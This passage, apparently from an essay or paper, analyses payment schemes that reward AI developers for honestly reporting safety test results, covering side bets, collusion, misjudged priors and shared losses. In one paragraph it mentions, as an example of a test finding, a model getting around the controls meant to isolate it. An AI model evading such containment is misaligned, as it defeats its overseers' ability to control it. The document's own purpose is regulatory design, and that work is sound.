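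The objection matters for AI developers because they have private information about more than a shared hazard. Two leaders with the same test results would expect the same reports from their rivals, even if a delay would cost one of them 5 and the other 15, so bets on those reports cannot reveal which leader has the higher cost. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, defend the standard assumption for cases such as competing mining firms, where a firm learns from a geological survey both how much the site is worth and what its competitors probably found. A safety test gives a developer similar information, but its cash position or sales forecast does not.

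The same problem arises when a developer finds a flaw peculiar to its own model, because the finding doesn't change what it expects its rivals to report. Condition B then fails, and no bet on rivals' reports can reward the developer for disclosing the flaw. Correlation can help reveal evidence only if that evidence at least partly predicts what others have found.

This objection is weaker for efficient decisions. If each developer's commercial stakes are independent of all the test results and of the others' stakes, condition C still holds whenever the test results alone satisfy condition B. The designer can charge any imbalance caused by one developer's stakes to another developer, for whom it averages out to zero.

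Real developers probably fall between the extremes of fully independent estimates and beliefs that reveal everything. *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes* (d'Aspremont and Crémer, 2025) criticizes the theory for focusing on those two extremes and characterizes which mechanisms work in between.

### Persuading informed developers to join

Correlation can also solve the AGV mechanism's participation problem. Kosenok and Severinov show that a balanced scheme can keep developers honest and still be worth joining for those that already know their estimates. The decision must give the participants a total expected payoff of at least zero. If it does, it is enough for beliefs to satisfy the Crémer–McLean condition and a new condition called *Identifiability*.

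Identifiability prevents "rigging the lottery". If developer 2 collects developer 1's fines, it may lie to make an honest report by developer 1 look false. Under Identifiability, whenever the pattern of reports differs from the one honesty would produce, at least one developer has made a report that could not be part of a lie by that developer alone. The designer can give the fines to that developer without rewarding the liar.

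The two conditions are also necessary. If either fails, then for some payoffs no efficient and balanced scheme attracts every developer. When both hold, the designer can divide the expected surplus in any way among developers and their possible estimates.

The fine on the lone dissenter already has the main property that Kosenok and Severinov need, because an honest developer expects to gain or lose nothing from it whatever its estimate. The decision is what keeps the leader away. At $a=0.8$, the leader expects to lose 0.8 from the authority's rule after a low estimate and 12.6 after a high one, or 6.7 on average. The followers gain an average of 3.5 each, so the three developers together gain 0.3. The following payments make it worthwhile for all of them to join:

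- The leader receives 12.6 if it reports "high" and 0.8 if it reports "low". The followers each pay half.
- If the followers' reports differ, the one that reported "high" pays the other 4.
- A developer that disagrees with both others pays a fine of 30, which they split.

The leader now breaks even on average after either estimate. A follower expects to gain about 0.1 after a low estimate and 0.2 after a high one. Nobody has a reason to refuse, and no outsider has to contribute.

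The fine is twice as large as before because the compensation gives a leader with a low estimate a new reason to report "high". It could collect an extra 11.8 by doing so and would lose only 1.6 from the additional delays. The fine has to be at least 28.3 to outweigh the difference of 10.2. A developer can therefore expect to break even but still risk having to pay several times what it gains from any delay.

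The two conditions hold for nearly all beliefs when there are at least three developers and no developer has more possible estimates than there are combinations of the others' estimates. The only exception is three developers with two possible estimates each, where Kosenok and Severinov calculate that Identifiability holds for 87.5 percent of probability distributions. The example here is of this kind and satisfies both conditions.

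An earlier version of Kosenok and Severinov's paper applies the theory to a public good. Four people each place either a high or a low value on a project, which is worth its cost only if at least three of them value it highly. The paper shows that with independent valuations, no voluntary and balanced scheme can be efficient if the gain with exactly three high valuations is small enough. But such a scheme can be efficient if the probability that all four valuations are the same rises slightly and every other combination becomes slightly less likely.

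Such a small change in beliefs can overcome the obstacle because the theory allows unlimited payments. As the correlation shrinks, the bets have to grow, just as the fine does when $a$ approaches one half. With any fixed limit on payments, a sufficiently weak correlation would not help.

Smaller payments can be enough if the budget does not have to balance in every case. Kosenok and Severinov cite work by Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite on participants who are "informationally small", meaning that the others' reports reveal the state of the world almost completely. One participant's lie then barely changes what the designer infers, and small transfers are enough to prevent it. Developers in a large group that tests for the same hazard might be informationally small, but three developers with imperfect tests would not be.

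### When three participants are not enough

"Nearly all" allows exceptions, and d'Aspremont and colleagues constructed the first known example with three participants in which no balanced scheme can implement the efficient decision. Each participant has four types, so there are 64 possible combinations. Sixteen are likely, and each of the other 48 has a small probability $\varepsilon$.

From any likely combination, each participant can gain 1 by telling one particular lie. These lies all lead to the same set of 16 unlikely combinations, and any of the three participants could have produced each of those by lying. When the designer sees one of these combinations, it can't tell whom to fine. The third participant's report doesn't help, because it fits every explanation equally well.

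No balanced payments work when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Deterring one participant from lying requires its transfers to total at least 16 more over the likely combinations than over the suspicious ones. Summed over all three participants, this difference must be at least 48. But a balanced scheme's transfers sum to zero in every combination, so the summed difference is zero.

The article states that the contradiction holds for $\varepsilon$ below 1/49. That limit is too high, because at $\varepsilon=1/64$ all combinations of types are equally likely, so the types are independent. Counting every term in the article's inequality gives a limit of 1/96. The example also requires that one participant's lie hurt the other two. Otherwise, the decision that follows from the lie would be better for the group than the supposedly efficient one.

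Condition B fails in this example for every value of $\varepsilon$, even when each type has different beliefs. The condition requires these lies to lose money, which gives twelve inequalities, one for each type of each participant. Adding them up gives $0 > 0$, which is impossible. Different beliefs are necessary for condition B but not sufficient.

Unlike the exception with two developers, this one is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make balanced payments possible again. But the payments required grow without limit as the probabilities approach those of the counterexample.

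## When developers agree to report low risk, or the designer has the wrong prior

With three or more developers, balanced payments can reward each one for an honest report. This works only if each developer expects the others to be honest and the designer knows what honest developers believe about one another. If either assumption fails, the same payments can reward a developer for hiding a warning.

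### Silence is also an equilibrium

In the earlier example, three developers' models share a hazard that is equally likely to be high or low, and each developer's estimate is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose a delay now costs every developer 5, whatever its estimate, and a public authority orders a delay when at least two developers report "high". The logarithmic scheme fines any developer that disagrees with both of the others. A fine of 6 keeps a developer honest if that developer expects the other two to be honest.

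But if all three always report "low", nobody pays a fine and there is no delay. A developer that reports "high" alone pays 6 without causing a delay, because the authority needs two such reports. Always reporting "low" is therefore an equilibrium too, and every developer prefers it to honest reporting, which leads to a delay half the time and an average loss of 2.5 for each of them.

Developers may not need to talk to each other to all stay silent. Suppose a developer with a high estimate is unsure whether its rivals will both be honest or both stay silent. Reporting "high" leaves it 0.56 better off if they are honest and 6 worse off if they are silent. It will therefore stay silent too if it thinks the chance that they will is above about 9 percent. A larger fine raises this threshold, but never above about 26 percent, because it also increases the loss from being the only one to report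 "high".

The leader and the two followers in the earlier example would gain as a group by agreeing to report "high" every time. Each follower then gains 7 and the leader loses 10 on average, so the three together get 4, compared with 0.3 under honest reporting. The followers could pay the leader to agree and still gain.

### Side bets that expose liars

d'Aspremont and colleagues offer a remedy in their 2003 article, an enlarged mechanism in which honesty is the only equilibrium. Each developer reports its estimate and may also choose a side bet on what the others will report. The other developers take the opposite side in equal shares, so the budget still balances. The designer permits only bets that would lose money on average if everyone were honest, whatever estimate the bettor has.

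For example, developer 1 could choose a bet that pays it 1 if developer 2 reports "low" and costs it 3 if developer 2 reports "high". If developer 2 is honest, developer 1 would lose 0.28 on average with a low estimate and 1.72 with a high one, so it declines the bet. If developer 2 always reports "low", developer 1 wins every time and would always gain more from a larger bet. Developer 1 therefore has no best choice, and the silent arrangement is no longer an equilibrium.

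The argument assumes that developers can stake unlimited amounts, which real developers cannot do. If a developer can lose at most 3 on any bet, silence is an equilibrium again. In that equilibrium, every developer places the most lucrative bet the rules permit, and the winnings cancel out. A developer that reported "high" would gain about 5.8 from the bets, because its rivals would lose theirs, but it would pay a fine of 6.

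Developers could also deceive the scheme by swapping the labels, so that "high" means low and "low" means high. To rule this out as well, the theorem requires that

$$p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\neq p(\theta'_{-i}\mid\theta'_i)\quad\text{whenever}\quad\theta_{-i}\neq\theta'_{-i}.$$

A developer must never assign the same probability to two different combinations of its rivals' estimates, even if its own estimate differs between the two cases. Nearly all beliefs meet this condition, but the symmetric example does not. In that example, a developer with a high estimate thinks there is a 52 percent chance that both rivals have high estimates, and one with a low estimate thinks there is the same chance that both have low ones.

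As a result, a developer with a low estimate whose rivals swap their labels expects the same reports as a developer with a high estimate whose rivals are honest. Any bet that exploits the swap would also make money among honest developers, so the designer cannot permit it. In this example, the side bets rule out silence but not swapped labels.

A less symmetric prior helps against developers who swap the labels "high" and "low". Suppose the prior chance of a high hazard were 40 percent. If the others swapped labels, a developer with a low estimate would expect two "high" reports 55 percent of the time. If everyone were honest, no developer would expect them more than 48 percent of the time. An even-money bet on two "high" reports would therefore lose money on average among honest developers, but make money for a developer with a low estimate when the others swap labels.

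### Binding agreements to misreport

Side bets work because each developer acts in its own interest. If the developers can commit to reporting "low" and placing no bets, nobody is left to exploit the lie. D'Aspremont and colleagues list robustness to coalitions among the questions they leave open.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies a government that decides how much of a public good to supply to two people whose valuations are positively correlated. An outsider proposes a side contract that tells the two what to report and moves money between them. The colluders do not know each other's valuations, so the side contract has to give them reasons to be honest with the outsider.

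Without collusion, even a tiny correlation lets the government use lotteries like Crémer and McLean's to choose the best quantity and leave the two people with no surplus. But the stakes grow as the correlation weakens and, as Laffont and Martimort point out, so does the gain from coordinating reports. To guard against collusion, the government has to supply less than the ideal quantity. As the correlation falls to zero, the outcome then moves smoothly towards the one for independent valuations, where collusion does no harm.

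Strong correlation is more useful because, when valuations almost always match, the government can break up the collusive agreement by refusing to supply anything if the reports differ. The expected loss is small because honest reports rarely differ.

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) are more optimistic about larger groups. They begin with a buyer and two suppliers whose costs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An ordinary auction gives the buyer an average price of 2/3, but colluding suppliers can push it up to 1. The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the supplier that bids higher, which then pays the other supplier its bid to do the work. The buyer then pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers arrange, and they gain nothing by rigging the bids.

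The general method gives the authority a constant payoff and the group whatever remains. When information is correlated, this requires the designer to have enough separate payments to adjust. With two participants who each have two possible estimates, the designer has 8 payments to satisfy 12 equations. Adding a third participant with three possible estimates makes it 36 payments and 29 equations. Che and Kim conclude that, for nearly all beliefs, collusion does not reduce the authority's payoff when there are at least three participants. They assume that participants are risk-neutral and decide whether to join before they collude.

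Their result generally fails for three participants with two possible estimates each, as in the example of the three developers. With correlated estimates, it also does not cover collusion by only some of the participants. If two of the three developers agree to always report "low" while the third stays honest, they prevent every delay. Neither is ever the lone dissenter, and they collect a fine of 6 from the third developer half the time.

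In Che and Kim's model, the authority knows what each decision is worth to it, as a buyer knows what a product is worth. But the value of a delay to the public depends on the hazard, which the developers are hiding. If they all report "low", a safety authority does not know how much to charge them for carrying on. Keeping the authority's payoff constant also requires the developers' payments to offset the public's loss from the decision, so in general the payments cannot sum to zero.

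An agreement among all the developers is less of a threat to the AGV mechanism, because the mechanism already makes the decision with the largest total payoff to them and its payments sum to zero. Collusion mainly threatens schemes that use correlation to impose a decision the developers would rather avoid.

### A designer who starts from the wrong odds

Even developers that never collude may stop reporting honestly if the designer misjudges their beliefs. Suppose the designer assumes a 50 percent chance that the hazard is high, and therefore fines a lone dissenter the same amount whether it reports high or low risk. Before running any tests, however, the developers thought the chance was only 10 percent.

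A developer with a high estimate now thinks the hazard is high with probability

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{4}{13}.$$

It suspects that its own result is a false alarm, and expects each rival to share it with probability

$$\frac{4}{13}\times0.8+\frac{9}{13}\times0.2=\frac{5}{13},$$

or about 38 percent. The designer assumed 68 percent. If the others are honest, this developer pays the fine 46 percent of the time when it reports "high" and only 22 percent of the time when it reports "low". It does better by hiding the warning.

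The table shows how the incentive depends on the developers' prior. It leaves out the effect of the report on the decision.

| Developers' prior chance of a high hazard | Chance that a given rival shares a high estimate | Average gain from reporting a high estimate honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 68% | 36% of the fine |
| **30%** | 58% | 16% of the fine |
| **20%** | 50% | 0 |
| **10%** | 38% | −23% of the fine |
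| **1%** | 22% | −55% of the fine |

Honesty pays only if a high estimate makes the developer think a high hazard is more likely than not. With accuracy $a$, this requires a prior above $1-a$, which is 20 percent here. Developers with a 1 percent prior would need tests that are more than 99 percent accurate. Truthful reporting is therefore most likely to fail for rare and severe hazards. A larger fine cannot fix this, because it increases the gain from lying in the same proportion.

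If the designer knows that the prior is 10 percent, the logarithmic formula corrects the problem by fining a lone "low" report about 2.4 times as much as a lone "high" one. This difference offsets the fact that a developer with a high estimate still expects most rivals to disagree. But outweighing a gain of $G$ from either lie now requires larger fines, about 8.9$G$ on a lone "low" report compared with 2.8$G$ under even odds.

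Misjudging only the accuracy of the tests is less serious, because a larger fine can correct for it. If the even prior is right, an honest report gains $(2a-1)^2$ times the fine on average, which is positive for any accuracy $a$ above one half. The fine may still be too small. A designer who believes accuracy is 0.8 sets a fine of 2.8$G$, but if accuracy is really 0.7, the expected penalty for a lie is only 0.44$G$.

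D'Aspremont and colleagues note that their results also hold when participants' beliefs do not come from a common prior, so the developers do not have to agree on one. But the designer then has to know each developer's beliefs.

### Rules that work whatever the developers believe

Economists have long worried about how much such schemes require the designer to know. In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (2013), a chapter first printed in 1987, Robert Wilson called for trading rules that do not depend on fine details of the participants' beliefs. A sealed-bid auction meets this standard, since the auctioneer can run it without knowing what the bidders think of one another, but the logarithmic scheme does not, because it uses the participants' beliefs about one another to set every payment.

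*Robust mechanism design*, by Bergemann and Morris, examines rules that must work for every possible set of beliefs. If the designer can use any payments, this is as demanding as requiring that each participant would still want to report honestly after learning everyone's true estimate. With private stakes, that is the stronger form of honesty that VCG provides. With a balanced budget, working for every set of beliefs can be less demanding, so some decisions may be achievable even though no single set of payments meets the stronger requirement. This leaves a little room for balanced schemes, but their payments would have to adapt to what the participants believe.

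Hellwig considers a narrower range of beliefs that fits the shared hazard well. In this range, participants' values for a public good are independent once the state of a common factor is known, but the designer does not know how likely each state is. Hellwig proves that, with more than two participants, no scheme that treats them all alike can produce efficient decisions, balance its budget in every case and keep participants honest for all such beliefs. The imbalance shrinks towards zero in very large groups, but that helps little with a handful of frontier developers.

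Zhou (2025) studies a designer who has a prior over part of the participants' private information and judges each mechanism by its worst result over everything consistent with that prior. One application is a group decision where the designer does not know what participants believe about one another. For AI developers, this would mean using well-measured facts, such as the accuracy of a standard test, and assuming the worst case for everything else.

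### Do beliefs reveal preferences?

Even a designer who knows the prior exactly cannot use bets on rivals' reports to distinguish two leaders with the same test results but different costs of delay. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, traces this problem to the unstated assumption behind full extraction that a participant's beliefs about others reveal its preferences.

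In Neeman's example, two people may pay for a shared project, such as a safety tool that both could use. The project costs less than 1, and each person values it at either 0 or 1. Each thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the other's valuation matches their own. Each person's choice between two bets then reveals their beliefs, and therefore their valuation, so the designer can charge them the full amount of that valuation.

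Suppose there is also a third type of person, who does not value the project but has the same beliefs as those who do. The bets still reveal people's beliefs but no longer reveal their valuations. When both people turn out to have the beliefs that go with a high valuation, one person's valuation gives no information about the other's. Each can again understate their valuation and hope that the other pays.

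The loss can be large. Neeman calculates the best mechanism for two people whose valuations are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the project costs 0.8 and only one of them wants it, it can go ahead only three quarters of the time. In Neeman's general model, the probability that a project goes ahead under a voluntary scheme falls towards zero as the group grows, even if the participants' information is highly correlated.

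Whether this objection applies depends on what counts as private information. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* defends the assumption that beliefs reveal preferences in models where a finite list of numbers describes each participant. The assumption typically holds there if participants form beliefs about enough different things and derive those beliefs from their information. These conditions fit a developer's test results better than its finances.

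*Robust Mechanism Design* (Morris and Bergemann, 2004), an earlier version of Bergemann and Morris's article, finds the same limit in a more general setting. When money can move freely, the designer can learn everyone's beliefs at no cost, but must still separate participants who have the same beliefs and different payoffs.

*Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Transfers* (Guo, 2019) suggests a way to make balanced and voluntary schemes work even for two participants, provided that beliefs do reveal preferences. The designer secretly commits to one payment rule and announces only a list of possible rules. Participants judge each report by whichever rule on the list would be worst for them, so the designer can use different rules to deter different lies. This works only if developers always assume the worst and the designer can keep the real rule secret. It would be hard to defend in a safety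 agreement that depends on public trust. The designer also still needs to know the developers' beliefs to write the list.

### Where a prior could come from

In principle, a designer could learn the prior from past reports. If estimates are independent given the hazard, two honest reports match with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, whatever the prior is. A match rate of 68 percent therefore implies an accuracy of 0.8, as long as the tests are better than chance. At that accuracy, if 26 percent of reports are "high", the prior must be 10 percent, because $0.2+0.6\times0.1=0.26$.

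In practice, the estimated prior would be rough, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points even if the designer had honest reports on 100 earlier hazards and knew how accurate the tests were. The designer could barely tell a prior of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, the point at which the even-odds scheme stops rewarding concealment. Shared flaws in the tests would make reports match more often and lead the designer to overrate the tests' accuracy. If developers had always stayed silent, the record would show them agreeing every time that there was no hazard, even when there was one.

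There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Near misses such as the Hugging Face incident are informative, but they are few, and outsiders hear mostly about those that companies disclose. However, the payments depend on how reports compare with one another, not on whether a catastrophe occurs, so the designer needs to know only how often tests produce a given finding, such as a model getting around the controls meant to isolate it. An outside body could collect this data by running the same tests on many models, including older ones whose details are no longer commercially sensitive. The authority would still have to judge how likely such a finding is to lead to disaster, because that determines when a delay is worthwhile.

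Test results on old models may also be a poor guide to new ones. Suppose those results suggest a 10 percent chance of a high hazard, but developers that have seen the next generation of models put it at 50 percent. Payments designed for 10 percent then reward false alarms. A developer with a low estimate expects each rival to report "high" 32 percent of the time, and it does better by reporting "high" too whenever that figure is above about 30 percent.

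A regulator can also work without a prior. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that each provider pay an entry fee and choose a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that providers that comply with the rules can expect to recover the fee and those that break them cannot. To do this, the regulator needs to know only which test-score distributions break the rules. The scheme works perfectly if and only if every random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rules. Otherwise, a provider could pass by alternating between two rule-breaking models.

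The regulator can use this approach on one provider at a time, so it doesn't require beliefs about rivals or their cooperation. But it depends on evidence that the regulator can sample repeatedly, such as accuracy or fairness. It cannot get a developer to reveal a warning sign that only its staff have seen. To elicit such information, a designer without a prior could ask developers to give their own answers and predict one another's, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum method.

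## One shared loss, unequal stakes: the formula fails even without correlation

The AGV formula also fails when developers share a loss, even if their estimates are independent. Frontier developers plausibly share one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, could shrink or destroy the whole industry, not just the company responsible.

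A shared loss does not in itself give anyone a reason to lie. Suppose again that one developer tests for cyberattacks and the other for biological weapons, that their results are unrelated, and that either kind of disaster would hurt both companies equally. Each developer's estimate, $s_1$ or $s_2$, is 0 or 4 with equal odds. A joint delay spares each developer an expected loss of

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}.$$

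The delay also costs the pair 3 in lost sales. If each developer bears half of that cost, each one's payoff from a delay is half of the pair's total, so the efficient decision is also the best one for each developer. A developer that lied could only change the decision to one that is worse for itself, so no payments are needed to keep the developers honest.

### When one developer bears the whole cost

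Conflict arises when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the leader loses 3 from the delay and the follower loses nothing. Both still benefit equally from the added safety.

| Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate | Leader's payoff from a delay | Follower's payoff | Total | Efficient decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | −3 | 0 | −3 | no delay |
| **4** | **0** | −1 | +2 | +1 | delay |
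| **0** | **4** | −1 | +2 | +1 | delay |
| **4** | **4** | +1 | +4 | +5 | delay |

Without payments, a leader with an estimate of 4 hides it if the follower is honest. Reporting 4 makes a delay certain, which is worth −1 or +1 to the leader and so 0 on average. If the leader reports 0, the delay happens only when the follower's estimate is 4, which is half of the time. The leader gains 1 in that case, for an average of 1/2.

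The follower has the opposite incentive. It never loses from a delay, so it may as well report 4 whatever it has found. In every equilibrium without payments, the pair delays every time. The pair's average gain is then 1, compared with 7/4 if it always made the efficient decision.

### Why the AGV payments reward exaggeration

The AGV formula credits the leader with the follower's expected benefit from the decision. When the loss is shared, that benefit depends partly on the leader's own estimate, which the formula can only take from the leader's report.

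If the leader reports 4, a delay is certain. Under the formula, the delay is worth 2 to a follower with an estimate of 0 and 4 to one with an estimate of 4, so the leader's credit is the average, 3. If the leader reports 0, a delay happens only when the follower's estimate is 4. Under the formula, that delay is worth 2, and it happens half the time, so the credit is 1. By the same method, the follower's credit is 0 for reporting 4 and −1/2 for reporting 0.

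The table shows what each developer expects from the decision and its own credit if the other is honest. Bold marks the best report.

| Developer and true estimate | Reports 0 | Reports 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader, 0** | 1/2 | **1** |
| **Leader, 4** | 3/2 | **3** |
| **Follower, 0** | 1/2 | **1** |
| **Follower, 4** | 3/2 | **3** |

The leader no longer hides a high estimate, but it now reports one when its true estimate is 0. Reporting 4 instead of 0 adds a delay only if the follower's estimate is also 0, and that delay prevents no loss to the follower. The formula still pays the leader 2 more for the false report, because it values every delay as if the leader's evidence were real.

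The follower exaggerates for the same reason. An unnecessary delay costs the leader 3, but when the follower falsely reports 4, the formula calculates that the leader also gains from the extra safety. In the only equilibrium, both developers always report 4. They delay every time, as they would without payments, and the follower also pays the leader 3.

VCG has the same flaw, so an outside funder would not help. The AGV payments create an incentive to lie even when the developers split the cost of a delay equally and would have been honest without the payments. With the payments, a developer with an estimate of 0 expects a payoff of 1/2 if it is honest and 1 if it reports 4.

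### Smaller payments that work

The developers can fix this with a smaller payment. Suppose the follower pays the leader a premium $m$ whenever the leader reports 4. A leader with an estimate of 4 gives up 1/2 by being honest, so the premium must be at least 1/2. A leader with an estimate of 0 expects −1/2 if it is honest and $-2+m$ if it exaggerates, so the premium can be at most 3/2. Any premium from 1/2 to 3/2 therefore keeps the leader honest, but the AGV premium is 2.

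The follower cannot influence this payment, so the payment does not change its incentives. With an estimate of 4, it expects 3 from an honest report and 2 from a false one. With an estimate of 0, it expects 1 either way. Honesty is therefore a best choice for the follower too.

Splitting the cost removes the tie. If the follower pays the leader 1.5 whenever they delay, each again receives half of the pair's total, and both strictly prefer to be honest. This gives the leader an average premium of 3/4. Neither developer ever loses from an honest, efficient decision, so both are willing to join even after seeing their own test results.

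*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which both players bear the loss from a catastrophe. The loss therefore cancels out when each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first, so both may deploy even when the expected result is negative for them. As a related remedy, Tan proposes sharing the prize, which reduces the advantage of being first, and making developers liable for harm, which raises the cost of unsafe deployment.

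The cost split is a simple case of a more general method. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) study group decisions in which each participant's payoff depends on everyone's information. When each participant's information is a single number, they construct payments that reflect how a report affects the other participants at the point where the decision changes.

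In the example, suppose estimates can take any value from 0 to 4 and the follower reports 0. A delay becomes efficient when the leader's estimate passes 3. At that point, the delay is worth 1.5 to the follower, so the leader receives 1.5 whether it reports 3.5 or 4. The leader can no longer raise its payment by exaggerating its estimate beyond what triggers the delay. The administrator need not know how likely each estimate is, but in general these payments may not balance the budget.

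### When a warning makes delay less attractive to the leader

These payments require that any information that makes an option more attractive to the developer who learns it also makes that option more attractive to the group. The cost split meets this condition because a higher estimate makes a delay more valuable to both developers.

A finding about a dangerous capability may not satisfy it, because the capability can also make the model more profitable. Suppose that with such a finding, a delay would cost the leader 5 and spare the follower 8. Without the finding, a delay would cost the leader 2 and spare the follower 1. The efficient decision is to delay only if the leader reports the finding.

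The leader will reveal the finding only if it receives at least 5 more than it would for staying silent. But a leader that has found nothing will invent a finding for any premium above 2. No single premium can both get the real finding revealed and deter an invented one, even if an outsider pays it.

The problem is harder when the developers have more than two options, such as delays of zero, three or six months. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) points out that a participant with only one piece of information can still value every option differently. Jehiel and Moldovanu's construction requires the options to fall in the same order whether they are ranked by how much a developer's information raises its own payoff or by how much that information raises the total payoff.

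### When the cost of delay is private too

Splitting the cost works only if the administrator knows the cost. In practice, the leader has private information about both its test results and its lost sales, and this can make it impossible to secure honest reports even when a worse test result makes delay more attractive to everyone.

Suppose the leader is either alarmed or untroubled. An alarmed leader has an estimate of 4 and would lose 3 in sales from a delay. An untroubled leader has an estimate of 0 and would lose only 1/2. The follower's estimate is still 0 or 4 with equal odds, and a delay still costs the follower nothing.

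A delay is always efficient when the leader is alarmed. When the leader is untroubled, it is efficient only if the follower's estimate is 4, because otherwise the leader loses 1/2 and nobody benefits.

- *The alarmed leader* gets 0 on average from a certain delay. If it poses as untroubled, there is a delay only when the follower's estimate is 4, and it gets 1/2 on average. It must receive at least 1/2 more for admitting that it is alarmed.
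- *The untroubled leader* gets 3/4 on average if it is honest. If it poses as alarmed, the delay is certain and it gets 1/2. It gives up only 1/4 by lying, so it will pose as alarmed for any premium above 1/4.

The premium would have to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/4. Making it depend on the follower's report does not help, because the estimates are independent, so both kinds of leader expect the same reports from the follower. Outside money would not help either, because the contradiction concerns only the leader.

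The untroubled leader is more willing to delay because delay costs it less, even though it has less reason to fear a disaster. Payments can reveal how much a leader wants a delay, but not whether the reason is the danger or the low cost. The follower cares which it is, because it shares the danger but not the leader's lost sales.

If the two kinds of leader are equally likely, the best any scheme can do is delay every time. This loses 1/2 whenever an untroubled leader faces a follower with an estimate of 0, and it makes the leader's tests useless for the decision.

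Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a general version of this result for participants whose information can take a continuous range of values. If the information is independent and has both a private part, such as the cost of delay, and a part that matters to others, such as a test result, there may be no scheme that is both efficient and truthful. This holds even if each participant's information affects the others only very slightly, and even if the scheme can run a deficit or a surplus.

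Their main theorem covers information that bears on several options at once. Suppose the developers must choose between a delay for cybersecurity work and a delay for biological safety work, and one developer has separate evidence about each. Let $a_1$ be the amount by which one more unit of cyber evidence raises the developer's own value of the cyber delay, and $A_1$ the amount by which it raises the group's total value. Define $a_2$ and $A_2$ in the same way for biological evidence. An efficient and truthful scheme then requires

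$$\frac{a_1}{a_2}=\frac{A_1}{A_2}.$$

For example, suppose one more unit of cyber or biological evidence raises the developer's own value of the matching delay by 1, but raises the group's value by 2 for cyber evidence and 3 for biological evidence. If the developer finds one more unit of each, its own preference between the two delays stays the same, so payments cannot get it to reveal what it found. But the group's preference shifts by 1 towards the biological delay, which may be enough to change the efficient decision.

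The two ratios are equal if stakes are private, because the developer's evidence then affects only its own payoff. They are also equal if evidence affects everyone in the same way. Outside special cases like these, they would be equal only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the numbers would make them differ. Independence, which allowed the AGV mechanism to work with private stakes, therefore helps little when developers share losses and have several kinds of private information.

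### How correlated evidence helps

Correlation can solve this problem by giving developers with different evidence different expectations. Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*, allow each participant's payoff to depend on everyone's information, assuming a finite number of possible findings. They show that suitable payments exist if the administrator has its own information that depends, even slightly, on all the relevant private information.

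An outside evaluator could supply such information about the leader. Suppose the evaluator's test comes out "dangerous" 60 percent of the time if the leader's estimate is 4 and 40 percent of the time if it is 0. A leader that claims to be alarmed receives 3/8 and must accept a bet in which it wins 1 if the result is "dangerous" and loses 1 if it is not.

The alarmed leader expects to win 0.2 on the bet, so it receives 0.575 on average, more than the 1/2 it needs. An untroubled leader expects to lose 0.2, so it would receive only 0.175 for posing as alarmed, less than the 1/4 it would need to make lying worthwhile. The follower can take the other side of the bet, because its own report does not affect the evaluator's result. The budget therefore balances with only two developers.

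The bet has to grow as the evaluator's test gets worse. If the chances of a "dangerous" result were 51 and 49 percent, the bet would have to be at least 6.25, although the leader never loses more than 3 from a delay.

Johnson and colleagues also find that payments exist without any such outside evidence if new information changes the participants' relative valuations of the options in sufficiently similar ways. The leader and the follower fit this condition when the cost of delay is known, because a worse test result makes delay more valuable to both by the same amount, even though they disagree about the delay.

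Without an outside evaluator, developers can bet on each other's reports instead, because condition B is still sufficient when losses are shared. Condition B never holds with only two developers, as d'Aspremont and colleagues note, so a pair would still need outside evidence. Kosenok and Severinov's conditions for a balanced scheme that informed developers are willing to join also allow for shared losses.

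These results assume a finite number of possible estimates, whereas Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility theorems allow a continuous range. Miller, Pratt and colleagues (2007) cover the continuous case in *Mechanism design with multidimensional, continuous types and interdependent valuations*. They suppose that there are at least three participants and that each one's findings change what it expects at least one other to report. For any sufficiently smooth decision rule, balanced payments can then lead to an equilibrium in which everyone reports almost truthfully.

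Like the logarithmic scheme, their payments treat each report as a forecast of another developer's report, but they use a quadratic score, which a third developer funds. If developer 1 reports $r_1$ and developer 2 reports $r_2$, developer 1's score is

$$2f(r_2\mid r_1)-\int f(x\mid r_1)^2\,dx,$$

where $f(\cdot\mid r_1)$ is the probability density that an honest developer 1 with estimate $r_1$ would assign to developer 2's estimate. A false report lowers the expected score by the square of the distance between the forecast it implies and the true one.

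Reports are only *almost* truthful because the score penalizes the square of the error. Suppose that overstating an estimate by $\delta$ gains a developer $3\delta$ from the decision and lowers its score by $k\delta^2$, where $k$ sets the size of the payments. A small enough exaggeration always benefits the developer, and the most profitable one is $3/(2k)$, or 0.01 when $k=150$. Larger payments bring the reports as close to the truth as the designer likes. Miller and colleagues leave open whether any payments could make the reports exactly truthful.

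As in other schemes of this kind, developers may also be able to coordinate on false reports that predict one another well. If the administrator has informative evidence of its own, however, it can score every developer against that evidence. No developer can then influence what the others' scores depend on, so with large enough payments every equilibrium is nearly truthful.

None of these bets can reveal a developer's commercial costs, which tell it nothing about its rivals' test results. But the AGV mechanism's basic idea, paying a developer for its effect on others, does not need such bets to reveal a private cost. The administrator can therefore combine the two methods if there are three or more developers, the number of possible findings is finite, the test results satisfy condition B, and costs are independent of the test results and of one another:

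1. Large enough bets on rivals' test results keep each developer honest about its own evidence.
2. Each developer also receives the value of the decision to the others, calculated from all the reports. Since it is already honest about its evidence, this calculation is correct, and it has no reason to lie about its costs.
3. The administrator divides any remaining deficit or surplus among the developers, as condition C allows.

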